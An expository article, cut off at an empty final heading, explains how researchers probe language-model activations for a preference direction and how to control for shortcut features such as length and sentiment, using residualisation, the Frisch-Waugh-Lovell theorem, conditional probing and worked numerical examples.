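# Preference Directions in Language Model Activations after Controlling for Length, Sentiment and Other Shortcut Features

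## Activations, probes and measured preferences

When a chat model has to choose between two tasks, it picks some tasks far more reliably than others. Researchers have looked for a preference direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Tasks the model picks score higher along this direction than tasks it passes over. Researchers usually find such a direction by training a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts the choices from the activations. But a probe can predict the choices accurately using features other than preference.

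Suppose a researcher shows a model several thousand pairs of tasks, records its picks, and trains a probe on the model's activations that predicts the picks on new tasks quite well. She then notices that the picked tasks tend to be longer and more cheerful than the others. For example, the model picks a request for a comic birthday speech with six named guests over a curt question about a tax penalty. The probe may have learned how much the model favours a task, or only a rough word count or the warmth of the text, since the activations carry information about both. It has probably learned a blend, because using any feature that rises with the picks lowers its training error. All these probes would score nearly the same on the researcher's data. Their scores would differ only on tasks where these features don't occur together, such as a short, gloomy request that the model picks anyway, and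 her data contain few of those. Length and cheerfulness are shortcut features here, meaning properties that let a probe predict preference without reading a representation of preference.

### The residual stream and linear probes

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its own output to it. After ten layers, the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of those ten layers. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, the vector has 5,376 coordinates. Its value at a given layer and token position is an activation, written x.

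The word "residual" has two meanings here. In statistics, a residual is a variable's value minus a regression's prediction of it. Controlling for length or sentiment produces residuals of this kind, and a residual direction is one that still predicts preference after such controls. The residual stream is named after the "residual connections" through which each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, and doesn't involve regression.

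A direction is a vector w with as many coordinates as the activation x. The score of x along w is the dot product w·x, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If w = (2, −1), the activation (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 = 5. The activation (4, 3) also scores 5, because the step from (3, 1) to (4, 3) is perpendicular to w. The score depends only on the activation's position along w.

A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier trained to predict a label from activations. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard reason for keeping it linear, which is that a probe should not be expressive enough to raise interpretability problems of its own. A large network trained on activations might compute the answer itself, and its success would then reveal little about what the model had already computed. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of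 LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) lists syntax, facts, sentiment, truthfulness and refusal among the things that earlier work detected with linear probes. These results are encouraging for the search for a preference direction, but if sentiment is linearly readable, a linear probe for preference can use it.

### From choices to utilities

Economists distinguish revealed preference, which is what someone chooses when given options, from stated preference, which is what they say they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two states of the world, asked which they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They class this as mainly a stated-preference method, and later studies borrow the procedure. Telling a model to choose one of two tasks and carry it out comes closer to revealed preference, because the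 model acts on its choice. Both procedures produce wins and losses, which have to be converted into numbers before a regression can predict them.

A single answer is weak evidence, because a change of wording or order can reverse it. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked in both orders, sampled repeatedly, and treated the share of wins as a probability. To turn probabilities into utilities they used a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of each option as a random draw from a bell curve, with mean μA and variance σA² for option A, and has the chooser pick whichever option draws higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, so

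P(A over B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If every option has the same variance, one can choose the unit of utility so that the denominator equals 1, which leaves

P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB).

The Bradley-Terry model puts a logistic curve in place of Φ:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

This second form has a particular justification for language models. A model that must answer with one token gives every token a raw score, its logit, and samples with probabilities proportional to exp(logit/temperature), where temperature controls how random the output is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this rule is equivalent to adding noise from a certain distribution to each logit and picking the token with the largest total. The log-odds of "A" against "B" are then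 the gap between their logits divided by the temperature, which is the Bradley-Terry model with each logit divided by temperature as the utility. However, a fitted utility has to describe a task in every pairing where it appears, while a logit applies only to a label in one prompt.

To see how the fitting works, suppose a model picks writing a story over solving a maths problem 73 times in 100, and the maths problem over filling in a form 84 times in 100. Since Φ(0.61) ≈ 0.73 and Φ(0.99) ≈ 0.84, the Thurstonian gaps are 0.61 and 0.99. The gap between story and form is therefore about 1.6, so the model should pick the story over the form about 95 times in 100. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds, 2.7 to 1 and 5.25 to 1, to get about 14 to 1, or 93 times in 100. Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry predictions rarely differ by much more than this. Only the gaps matter, so we can shift the three Thurstonian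 utilities together until they average zero, which gives 0.74 for the story, 0.13 for the maths problem and −0.87 for the form.

The model can fail on the third pair. If the story is chosen over the form only 40 times in 100, the preferences form a cycle, and no assignment of one number to each task will fit them. Mazeika and colleagues found that the probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% for the largest language models they tested. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities for 28 combinations of language model and subject area, and every fit correctly predicted more than 85% of held-out comparisons.

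Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose among financial assets and found that rankings were fairly stable but strengths of preference were less so. Moving an option to another place in the menu could change how much the model valued it, and adding a third asset that was plainly worse could change the strength of preference between the first two. Showing only two options at a time avoids the effect of a third option, and randomizing their order averages out the effect of position. Still, a probe for utilities has to predict the size of the gaps between options as well as their ranking, and the gaps are measured less reliably.

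### The running case: task choices in two models

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to Gemma-3-27B and to Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open-weight model. They drew 6,000 tasks, each a single user prompt, from five public collections: WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT), Alpaca (short instructions), MATH (competition problems), BailBench (requests that tend to provoke refusal) and STRESS-TEST (prompts in which values conflict). The model saw two tasks at a time, in random order, and chose which to complete. The researchers then used maximum likelihood to estimate one utility per task, finding the utilities that made the observed choices most probable.

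The activations come from a different set of prompts, each containing a single task and no question about which task the model would rather do. Gilg and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the turn boundary, the few tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. For Gemma they used the special token that closes the user's turn, and for Qwen the newline token just before the reply. They chose the token position and layer for each model by performance on held-out tasks.

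The probe reads one task at a time, so it cannot compare tasks or exploit a habit of picking whichever option comes first. It has to score each task separately, and the scores have to reproduce choices that the model made elsewhere.

The probe itself is a ridge regression. Given the activation xᵢ and fitted utility μᵢ of each training task, it finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

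Σᵢ (μᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖².

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a penalty α. The penalty is needed because the Gemma probe has 5,376 weights and only 4,000 training tasks, so ordinary least squares could generally reproduce every training utility exactly, including the measurement noise. Gilg and colleagues chose α using another 1,000 tasks and kept the last 1,000 for testing.

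Because ridge regression penalizes large weights, it favours features that vary widely across activations, since these can change the score a lot with small weights. In the opening case, this means that if length shifts the activations a lot and the model's liking for a task shifts them only a little, ridge regression will tend to rely on length, even when liking predicts the model's choices better.

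Two numbers summarise how well a probe performs. Held-out correlation is the Pearson correlation r between predicted and fitted utilities on tasks not used in training. It ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the scale or zero point of the predictions. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picked the task with the higher predicted score, and guessing gives 50%.

Correlation and pairwise accuracy can diverge. The story, the maths problem and the form from the earlier example have utilities of 0.74, 0.13 and −0.87. If a probe scores them 0.3, 0.4 and −0.9, the correlation is about 0.90, but the probe ranks the story below the maths problem and so gets only two of the three pairs right, counting the more frequent pick as correct. A probe can achieve a high correlation by capturing mainly the large gaps in utility. In a pool that mixes competition maths with requests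 for help in committing fraud, a probe could have a fairly high correlation if it separated the harmful requests from everything else and ordered the rest at random.

### The model's choices and people's labels

Much of the literature on "preference" in activations does not study what a model picks. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) ran a small model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, over conversations from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which a person chose the better of two replies. The model itself made no choices. A linear probe on its hidden states identified the reply that the person preferred in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs. An earlier version of the paper reported 84.5%, but it tested the probe on rows derived from the probe's training pairs, whereas a held-out test must keep both members of a pair on the same side of the split.

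*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also takes its labels from outside the model, from the UltraFeedback dataset. It subtracts the activation at the last token of the rejected reply from the activation at the last token of the chosen one, and trains a logistic probe on the difference. As Kirin points out, a linear probe compares two replies only by scoring each one separately and subtracting the scores, since w·(xA − xB) = w·xA − w·xB. The probe therefore has the same form as the single-task probe of Gilg and colleagues, but the two differ in the source of their labels.

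Tang and colleagues asked models questions such as whether sadness or happiness is more positive, and trained a Bradley-Terry probe on the activations at the two words. For some models the label was the model's own answer, and for others it was whether people had put the word on a positive or a negative list. They consider the model's own answers better for studying the model itself, because the ground truth then comes from the model.

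A probe that predicts human labels shows only that the model encodes something people like. People like replies that are polite, accurate and to the point, and a model trained on a lot of text will represent politeness whether or not it influences which tasks the model picks. Mazeika and colleagues similarly warn against mistaking the scores of reward models, which developers train on human feedback to score replies, for a language model's own values. Human preferences and a model's preferences are easy to confuse because developers train chat models on human ratings, which pushes the models' choices towards what people like. Human labels and labels based on the model's choices will therefore often agree, but a claim about what a model prefers needs evidence from its choices.

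Evidence from choices still does not settle the opening case, because a probe trained on choices may detect either of two kinds of representation. A descriptive representation encodes what an option is like, for example that an ice cream is cold. An evaluative representation, as Gilg and colleagues use the term, encodes how favourable the option is to the model in its present context, for example that the same ice cream is good.

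## Shortcut features: length, sentiment and others

Controlling for a shortcut feature of a task can remove part of the preference a researcher wants to measure, because the feature may be a reason for that preference. For example, if someone likes an ice cream partly because it is cold, controlling for coldness discards part of that liking. Whether a control helps depends on why the feature correlates with preference, and the correlation alone isn't enough to determine that.

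### Four ways a feature can go with preference

Sometimes a feature is a common cause of the activation pattern and the choice. A long task takes up most of a two-task prompt, and the model might pick it for that reason alone. The activations also carry information about length, so the diagram is

activation ← length → choice.

Preference appears nowhere in it. Controlling for length removes a misleading correlation and costs nothing.

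A feature can also be a cause of preference. If the model favours short tasks because they are short, then

length → preference → choice,

with two more arrows running from length and from preference to the activation. A control for length still keeps the probe from using length as a stand-in, but it also removes every difference in preference that length produced. If length accounts for 36% of the variance in the utilities, only the other 64% is left to predict. A residual direction found this way shows what the model favours among tasks of equal length, which is narrower than what it favours. A model whose only preference was for short tasks would seem to have no preferences at all.

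Over-control means removing real preference signal along with a shortcut. It does most damage when the feature is part of preference. Positive valence, the goodness of a thing as opposed to its badness, is the usual candidate. The diagram has no arrow between valence and preference, because one contains the other:

preference (valence and other components) → choice.

The preference task of Tang and colleagues is an extreme case because the model has to pick the more positive of two words or phrases. Positivity determines the label, so controlling for it would also remove the variation in the label.

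Finally, a feature can be an effect of preference. The model may write longer replies to tasks it favours, but hard tasks need long replies too:

preference → reply length ← difficulty.

Controlling for reply length removes some preference signal, because reply length carries information about preference. It can also create a false signal. Among tasks with equally long replies, the favoured ones will tend to be easier, because a task that was both favoured and hard would have drawn a longer reply. A direction that encodes difficulty could then predict which tasks the model picks, even if difficulty and preference were unrelated across all the tasks. Controlling only for features that exist before the model responds is safer. Prompt length is one such feature in Gilg and colleagues' experiment, because they took their prompts from existing collections.

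### How researchers measure the features

Length and formatting can be measured by counting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts the characters and paragraph breaks in a reply. Such counts are exact, but they may measure the wrong thing. For example, the prompt "List every prime number below 10,000" is six words long but asks for 1,229 numbers, so prompt length will not reveal whether a model avoids laborious tasks.

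The experimenter sets the position of each option and so knows it exactly, but randomizing position doesn't make it harmless. A model that always picked the first option would give every task a win rate of about one half, which looks like indifference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports this problem for eight questions of taste, such as choosing a café name or a melody. Anthropic's Opus model split its answers almost evenly, which could mean either that it was indifferent or that it always chose the same position.

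Each task's source dataset is also known exactly, but the datasets differ in topic, tone, length and harmfulness all at once. Gilg and colleagues refitted the utilities and the Gemma probe five times, each time leaving out one of the five datasets. They compared each new direction with the original by its cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.96 without the refusal-provoking requests of BailBench and 0.71 without Alpaca, so the direction depends to some extent on the mix of tasks. Leaving out BailBench was a smaller change, because it supplied only 400 of the 4,000 training tasks, against 1,000 from Alpaca. The high BailBench figure is therefore weak evidence that harmful requests matter little to the direction.

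Labelling tasks by topic and harmfulness requires judgement. Gilg and colleagues had a language model sort the tasks into 14 topics, which are coarse: "math" covers both sums and proofs. For a separate test, they paired harmful requests with benign rewrites on the same topic, and kept a pair if at least two of three language-model judges accepted both labels. A human check of 30 prompts agreed with 29 of the labels. The role of harmfulness is unclear even when the labels are accurate. If training gave the model a rule for avoiding harmful requests that doesn't depend on how it values them, harmfulness is a common cause. If training instead made the model disfavour such requests, harmfulness is a cause of preference, and controlling for it removes some of the model's strongest preferences.

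Sentiment is the least exact of these measurements. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena (now called Arena), used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the tone of chatbot replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive. LMArena instructed Gemini to judge only the style of a reply and ignore the positivity of its subject. Different instructions would have produced a different variable under the same name. Errors in the labels also weaken the control, which then removes only part of the feature.

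### Length in human labels and reward models

Most of the published evidence on length concerns human labels, not a model's own choices. It comes from reward models, which are similar to probes. A reward model is usually a language model with a scoring layer on top of its last activation, and developers train it on pairs of replies with the Bradley-Terry rule. The main difference from a probe is that this training also changes the language model itself.

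In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and measured the correlation between length and reward among replies to the same prompt. The table lists these correlations and the share of labels one could predict by always picking the longer reply.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer reply preferred | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
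| WebGPT | human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | synthetic | 63.1% | 0.67 |

A weak correlation between length and the preference labels became a strong dependence on length in the trained reward models. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the training examples. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions tended to follow length even when those predictions were wrong. The same could happen with a probe, so a weak correlation between length and the labels does not show that the probe makes little use of length.

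Singhal and colleagues also balanced the WebGPT pairs by length. The correlation dropped to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model may have learned little besides length, but balancing also discards training pairs, which could itself lower accuracy. They allow that length may be a legitimate feature, since longer answers can be more informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) similarly argues that the features reward models exploit each carry some signal about quality, and that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), however, found that the winning replies in clinical comparisons were longer, although preference was associated with worse scores on safety-critical criteria.

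The size of the effect varies considerably. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports correlations between length and reward of only 0.18 to 0.39 on HH-RLHF, depending on the underlying language model. Developers have since trained reward models not to favour length, and some of these models now penalise it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with an incorrect answer, a correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. These averaged 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. Padding should not affect how often the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one, but it raised that rate for an older model based on DeBERTa and lowered it for several newer ones.

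Yet one of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still gave higher rewards to longer replies on the varied prompts of the RewardBench2 benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27 (compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model). This is compatible with the model penalising padding, because longer replies ordinarily often contain more content, whereas Fein and colleagues added length to answers that were already complete. The correlation alone would have suggested that the model rewards length itself.

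The surface features that predict the human label differ even between subsets of one benchmark. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for such features in RewardBench2. In the Ties subset, length had an odds ratio of 2.0. In Focus, most of the signal came from the length and formatting of the rejected replies. In Precise_IF, none of 95 candidate features was significant. A control fitted on one collection of texts may therefore be wrong for another.

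### Style and sentiment as variables in a regression

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. It ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry regression. LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, added style features to this regression, namely the length of the answer in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The difference in length between two answers gets its own coefficient, just as each model gets its own score. A model's score then estimates its strength against an opponent whose answers have the same style.

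The later version added emojis and the five classes of tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. In Arena's raw win rates, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena left the formatting features out of the regression, but this doesn't establish that the effect is independent of formatting.

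However, users don't always prefer the more positive answer. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking the chatbot to insult them and rewarding it for doing so. A control that treated sentiment as a single scale from bad to good would miss this pattern. Arena's separate sentiment classes can capture it on average, but they cannot distinguish users who wanted an insult from those who didn't.

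These results are observational, and Arena acknowledges that positive answers may simply be better. If so, the adjusted ranking underrates models whose better answers also have a positive tone.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A more direct test is to change one attribute of a text and leave everything else alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used GPT-4o to rewrite texts in this way, for example turning a positive film review into a negative one, and measured the change in reward. But GPT-4o also makes other changes, such as correcting spelling.

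The RATE paper uses film reviews to show how much a rewriter's incidental changes matter. Words were scrambled in the reviews that began with a vowel, and the other reviews were left intact. The first letter should make no difference to a reward model. One scrambled review scored −7.6, and GPT-4o's rewrite of it to begin with a consonant scored −5.6. The two-point gain came from corrected spelling, since the score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel. RATE therefore compares the first rewrite with the second and leaves the original out. The effects of the incidental changes cancel if those changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute.

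Reber and colleagues compared this estimate with a naive one, the difference in average reward between texts with and without the attribute. Across several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. This conclusion goes further than the padding results of Fein and colleagues, who found real effects of length in both directions. In both experiments, though, an uncontrolled correlation was a poor guide to the effect of length.

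For sentiment, by contrast, the naive estimates were too small. A researcher who chose controls by looking for large raw differences could therefore have ranked length first and omitted sentiment.

### The sentiment direction, and why sentiment is the hardest case

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) showed in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that sentiment is easy to read from activations, at least in the small GPT-2 and Pythia models, so a linear probe for preference could make use of it. They built short film reviews from a template and looked for a direction that separated positive adjectives from negative ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, five methods, including a logistic probe and a difference of means, gave directions with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

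The models also used this direction. Tigges and colleagues took real reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and ablated the sentiment direction, removing it from the activations during the run. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing the direction at commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must be storing the sentiment of the surrounding text there for later use. It may well do the same at the turn boundary, where Gilg and colleagues read their activations. If so, a preference probe trained there could rely on a stored summary of the task's sentiment.

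A single direction does not fully describe how a model represents sentiment. Tigges and colleagues found sentiment directions with five methods, then swapped the component along each direction between positive and negative phrases. The direction they had trained to change the model's output flipped 53.5% of Pythia-1.4b's answers, while the other four each flipped between 12% and 17%. So similar directions can differ in how much the model relies on them. Tigges and colleagues also suspect that the sentiment direction would split into more specific kinds of sentiment, and they found a separate direction for emotionally loaded words, whether positive or negative.

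Sentiment is the hardest feature to control for because it can refer to a task's tone, its subject or the model's own stance towards it. A warmly worded request for a eulogy has a friendly tone and a sad subject, and the model's stance towards writing it may be positive or negative. Tone and subject describe the task, while the stance is an evaluation of it and is what the researcher is looking for. But a model that learned from human writing may well represent all three in overlapping ways. Gilg and colleagues recount some evidence for this from Lu, Song and Wang, who found in 2025 that a "valence-assent axis" controls a model's choices in value, sentiment and truth tasks. If the representations overlap, controlling for tone also removes some of the stance.

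Fein and colleagues found over-control of this kind with another feature, stated confidence. For each answer, they recorded which level of confidence (low, medium or high) a reward model scored highest, and correlated this with whether the model had identified the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, so the same control removed a shortcut from one model and useful information from the other. For agreement, they found no linear correction that made a reward model less likely to endorse users' mistakes without some other harm, such as making it less likely to endorse their correct answers.

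Some benchmarks define sentiment as a bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses JudgeBiasBench, which lists sentiment with length and sycophancy under "Superficial Quality Bias". This classification is reasonable for a developer who wants a reward model to ignore tone, but someone asking whether a model has preferences can't start from it, because it assumes that sentiment is irrelevant to that question.

A sentiment control is therefore more informative if the direction still predicts the picks afterwards, because the direction then captures more than the measured sentiment. If it no longer predicts them, the regression cannot show whether the direction tracked only sentiment or the control removed the preference signal along with the sentiment.

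Pairs in which the model picks a gloomy task over a cheerful one would help separate preference from sentiment. A probe that tracked only cheerfulness would get every such pair wrong, so one that got most of them right would have to be using something else, though that could still be length or topic. BiasReducer does something similar for length, by collecting Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted.

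## Regressing shortcut features out of a probe

A researcher who has measured length, tone and topic for every task can use those features to predict both the utilities and the activations, subtract the predictions, and train the probe on what is left. Statisticians call this residualising. If the new probe still predicts utilities on tasks it was not trained on, its weights form a residual direction.

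### The procedure

Take the 6,000 tasks of Gilg and colleagues. Write u for a task's utility and z for its list of feature values.

1. Choose the features, for example log length, tone and topic, before looking at any probe results.
2. Split the tasks into sets for training, for choosing the ridge penalty and for testing.
3. On the training tasks only, fit a regression that predicts utility from the features, û = a₀ + a·z, and another that predicts each coordinate of the activation. Gemma needs 5,376 of these, which together make x̂ = b₀ + Bz.
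4. Subtract the predictions to get ũ = u − û and x̃ = x − x̂.
5. Fit the ridge probe that predicts ũ from x̃ on the training tasks. Its weights are w.
6. For each test task, compute ũ and x̃ with the coefficients from step 3, and correlate w·x̃ with ũ.

Choosing the shortcut features and regression settings in advance matters because a researcher who can change them afterwards can keep trying until the preference direction survives or vanishes. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) used ridge regression to predict a semantic embedding from the structure of a planning problem, then subtracted the prediction from the embedding. The method scored 0.412 with the default penalty of 1 and 0.753 with a penalty of 100. The paper doesn't claim the higher score, because that penalty hadn't been chosen on validation data and then confirmed once on the test problems.

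Step 3 uses only the training tasks because a regression fitted to all 6,000 would let the test tasks influence the training residuals. Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when they predict a person's traits from a scan. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* distinguishes regressing confounds out of the whole dataset from doing so separately in each fold, one of several rotating splits into training and test data. *Family lexicon*, which studied brain responses to familiar names, regressed out name length separately in each fold, fitting the regression on the training split and using the residuals in both training and testing.

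Some papers use "residualise" for a different operation. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), for instance, projects a length direction out of every activation instead of subtracting a prediction based on each text's measured length.

### Why this matches a joint regression

One could instead put the activations and the features into a single regression, u = w·x + γ·z + error, and read off w. Both methods give the same w by the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) has a short proof.

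Let each row of X be a training task's activation, and each row of Z its features plus a constant 1. Let u now be the column of all the training utilities. Define

M = I − Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ.

Multiplying a column of numbers by M gives its residuals from a regression on Z, so MZ = 0. The joint least-squares fit is

u = Xŵ + Zγ̂ + e,

where the errors e are orthogonal to every column of X and Z. Multiply both sides by M. The Z term disappears, and Me = e because e has no component along Z, so

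Mu = MXŵ + e.

The errors are also orthogonal to MX, since (MX)ᵀe = XᵀMe = Xᵀe = 0. This condition defines the least-squares fit of Mu on MX. Regressing the residualised utilities on the residualised activations therefore gives the same ŵ and errors as the joint regression.

It is crucial to residualise the activations X. Residualising the utilities u as well is optional, because it changes the errors but not ŵ. Residualising only u generally gives the wrong ŵ, because the activations still contain their length component.

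The Gemma probe needs a version for ridge regression. Yamada (2017), in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem for the lasso and the ridge regression*, showed that the theorem still holds if the penalty does not apply to the features being removed. The joint problem is then to minimise

‖u − Xw − Zγ‖² + α‖w‖².

Hold w fixed for a moment. Nothing penalises γ, so the best γ comes from an ordinary regression of u − Xw on Z, which leaves the residuals M(u − Xw). Substituting these gives

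‖Mu − MXw‖² + α‖w‖²,

which is the ridge regression in step 5.

The argument fails if γ is penalised too. The penalty shrinks γ, so the regression on Z leaves in part of the features' contribution, and w absorbs some of it. *Synthetic Surrogate Functional Regression (SSFR)* (2026) derives this leakage term for a brain-imaging model and shows that it vanishes when the penalty is zero. The mistake is easy to make because standard ridge software penalises both sets of coefficients when the features and activations are in one matrix. Residualising first avoids the problem, as does multiplying the features by a large constant, which makes their coefficients so small that the penalty hardly affects them.

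The equivalence also holds on new tasks, provided that their residuals are computed with the training coefficients. The joint model's coefficients satisfy γ̂ = a − Bᵀw, apart from the constant, so its error on a test task is exactly ũ − w·x̃. The test residuals will usually still correlate slightly with length, because step 3 removed the correlation only in the training data. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (2026) handles this by freezing the fitted predictor and then regressing both its output and the label on the features within the evaluation half, which makes the residuals there exactly orthogonal to the features. This is reasonable for a few features, but in the paper's own application the controls were embeddings of 768 to 1,888 numbers, with roughly 25,000 to 27,000 evaluation texts, and its bound on the estimation error no longer applied.

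A probe trained directly on choices, using the Bradley-Terry or another logistic model, needs a small change. A pick is a yes or a no, and subtracting a regression prediction from it doesn't leave another pick. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) separates two parts of the theorem. One allows a researcher to replace x with x̃ while Z stays in the model, and the other allows her to drop Z. Only the first carries over to nonlinear models. So the features have to stay in the regression, as differences between the two tasks:

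log-odds of picking A over B = w·(xA − xB) + γ·(zA − zB).

This is how Chatbot Arena controls for style, with the activations taking the place of the scores of individual chatbots.

All these versions apply the control in the regression and leave the model's activations unchanged. The raw score w·x can still rise with length, because it equals w·x̃ plus the dot product of w with the part of the activation that length predicts.

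### A worked example

Suppose that on held-out tasks a probe's score correlates at 0.6 with utility and 0.5 with length, and that utility correlates at 0.4 with length. If all three variables are scaled to variance 1, length contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the correlation between score and utility, which leaves 0.4. Length also accounts for 0.5² = 0.25 of the score's variance and 0.4² = 0.16 of utility's, so the residuals have variances of 0.75 and 0.84.

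The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals:

(0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4) / √(0.75 × 0.84) = 0.50.

Other ways of using the same three correlations give other figures.

| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Residualise both | r = 0.50 | How closely do score and utility agree once length's linear contribution to each is gone? |
| Residualise the score only | r = 0.46 | How well does the part of the score unrelated to length predict the whole of utility? |
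| Residualise the utility only | r = 0.44 | How well does the raw score predict the part of utility that length leaves unexplained? |
| Add the score to a regression on length | R² rises from 0.16 to 0.37 | How much more of the variation in utility can one predict with the score than with length alone? |

Squaring 0.46 gives 0.21, the rise in R² (the share of variance explained). Dividing 0.21 by the 0.84 that length left unexplained gives 0.25, the square of the partial correlation. A paper could therefore correctly report either 21% or 25% as the share of variance the probe adds. The lowest figure is 0.44 because the raw score still varies with length, which no longer helps to predict the residualised utility.

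Residualising the target as well as the representations can change the reported scores considerably. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) measured how well the representations inside chemistry models predict an electronic property of molecules, beyond what chemical composition predicts. It first residualised only the representations. When it also residualised the target, the scores rose substantially, and one model's representations explained 83% of the variance that composition left unexplained. The ranking of the models barely changed.

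The regression coefficients also illustrate the theorem. In a joint regression of utility on score and length, the coefficient of the score is 0.4/0.75 = 0.53. Residualising both the score and the utility on length gives the same value, as does residualising the score alone, but residualising only the utility gives 0.40. Adding a ridge penalty on length alone, equal to the sum of squares of the length variable, raises the coefficient of the score to 0.57, more than halfway from 0.53 to the 0.60 it would have without any control.

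Controlling for length can also raise the correlation. If utility had no correlation with length, the partial correlation would be 0.6/√0.75 = 0.69, higher than the original 0.6, because length would only add noise to the score.

In the example, score and length together explain 0.37, of which 0.21 comes only from the score, 0.01 comes only from length, and 0.15 could come from either. Residualising assigns all of that 0.15 to length. This is over-control if length is a cause of preference, and the three correlations can't show whether it is.

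### Conditional probing

The rise in R² belongs to a broader family of comparisons, in which a researcher adds activations to a model that already has the features. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, worked out a version for any measure of performance. They contrast it with the common practice of training one probe on the representation and one on a baseline, and subtracting:

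baselined gain = Perf(activations) − Perf(features)

conditional gain = Perf(features and activations) − Perf(features).

The baselined gain can be misleading when the activations and the features predict different parts of the label. Suppose a score correlates at 0.3 with utility and is uncorrelated with length, while length correlates at 0.4 with utility. The score alone explains 9% of the variance in utility and length alone explains 16%, so the baselined gain is −7 points. Together they explain 25%, so the conditional gain is 9 points. The score adds information that length doesn't have, but the baselined gain is negative because the score doesn't also include the information in length.

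Hewitt and colleagues used a model's initial word embeddings as the baseline and measured how much information about grammar later layers added. For RoBERTa, an older transformer, the baselined results suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. Conditioning on the embeddings showed that the part-of-speech information they lack persists much deeper, and that only the information they already contain decays. For sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern.

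*Confounds in neuroimaging* objects to including confounds in a predictive model because they contain exactly the information the prediction shouldn't use. The objection is sound for the combined model's total performance, which a long list of shortcut features could make high even if the activations added nothing. It doesn't apply to the gain from adding the activations, since the baseline already includes those features. With a ridge probe, the shortcut features again have to be left unpenalized, or the gain will include length information carried by the activations.

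One can also run the regression in the opposite direction. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts the activations from a set of features, then drops one feature at a time and measures how much the prediction error grows. For preference, the features would be length, tone, topic and utility, and the growth in error after dropping utility would measure what utility explains beyond the other three. That growth could be tiny even if utility's contribution is real, because preference might occupy only one direction among 5,376.

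### Strata and matched pairs

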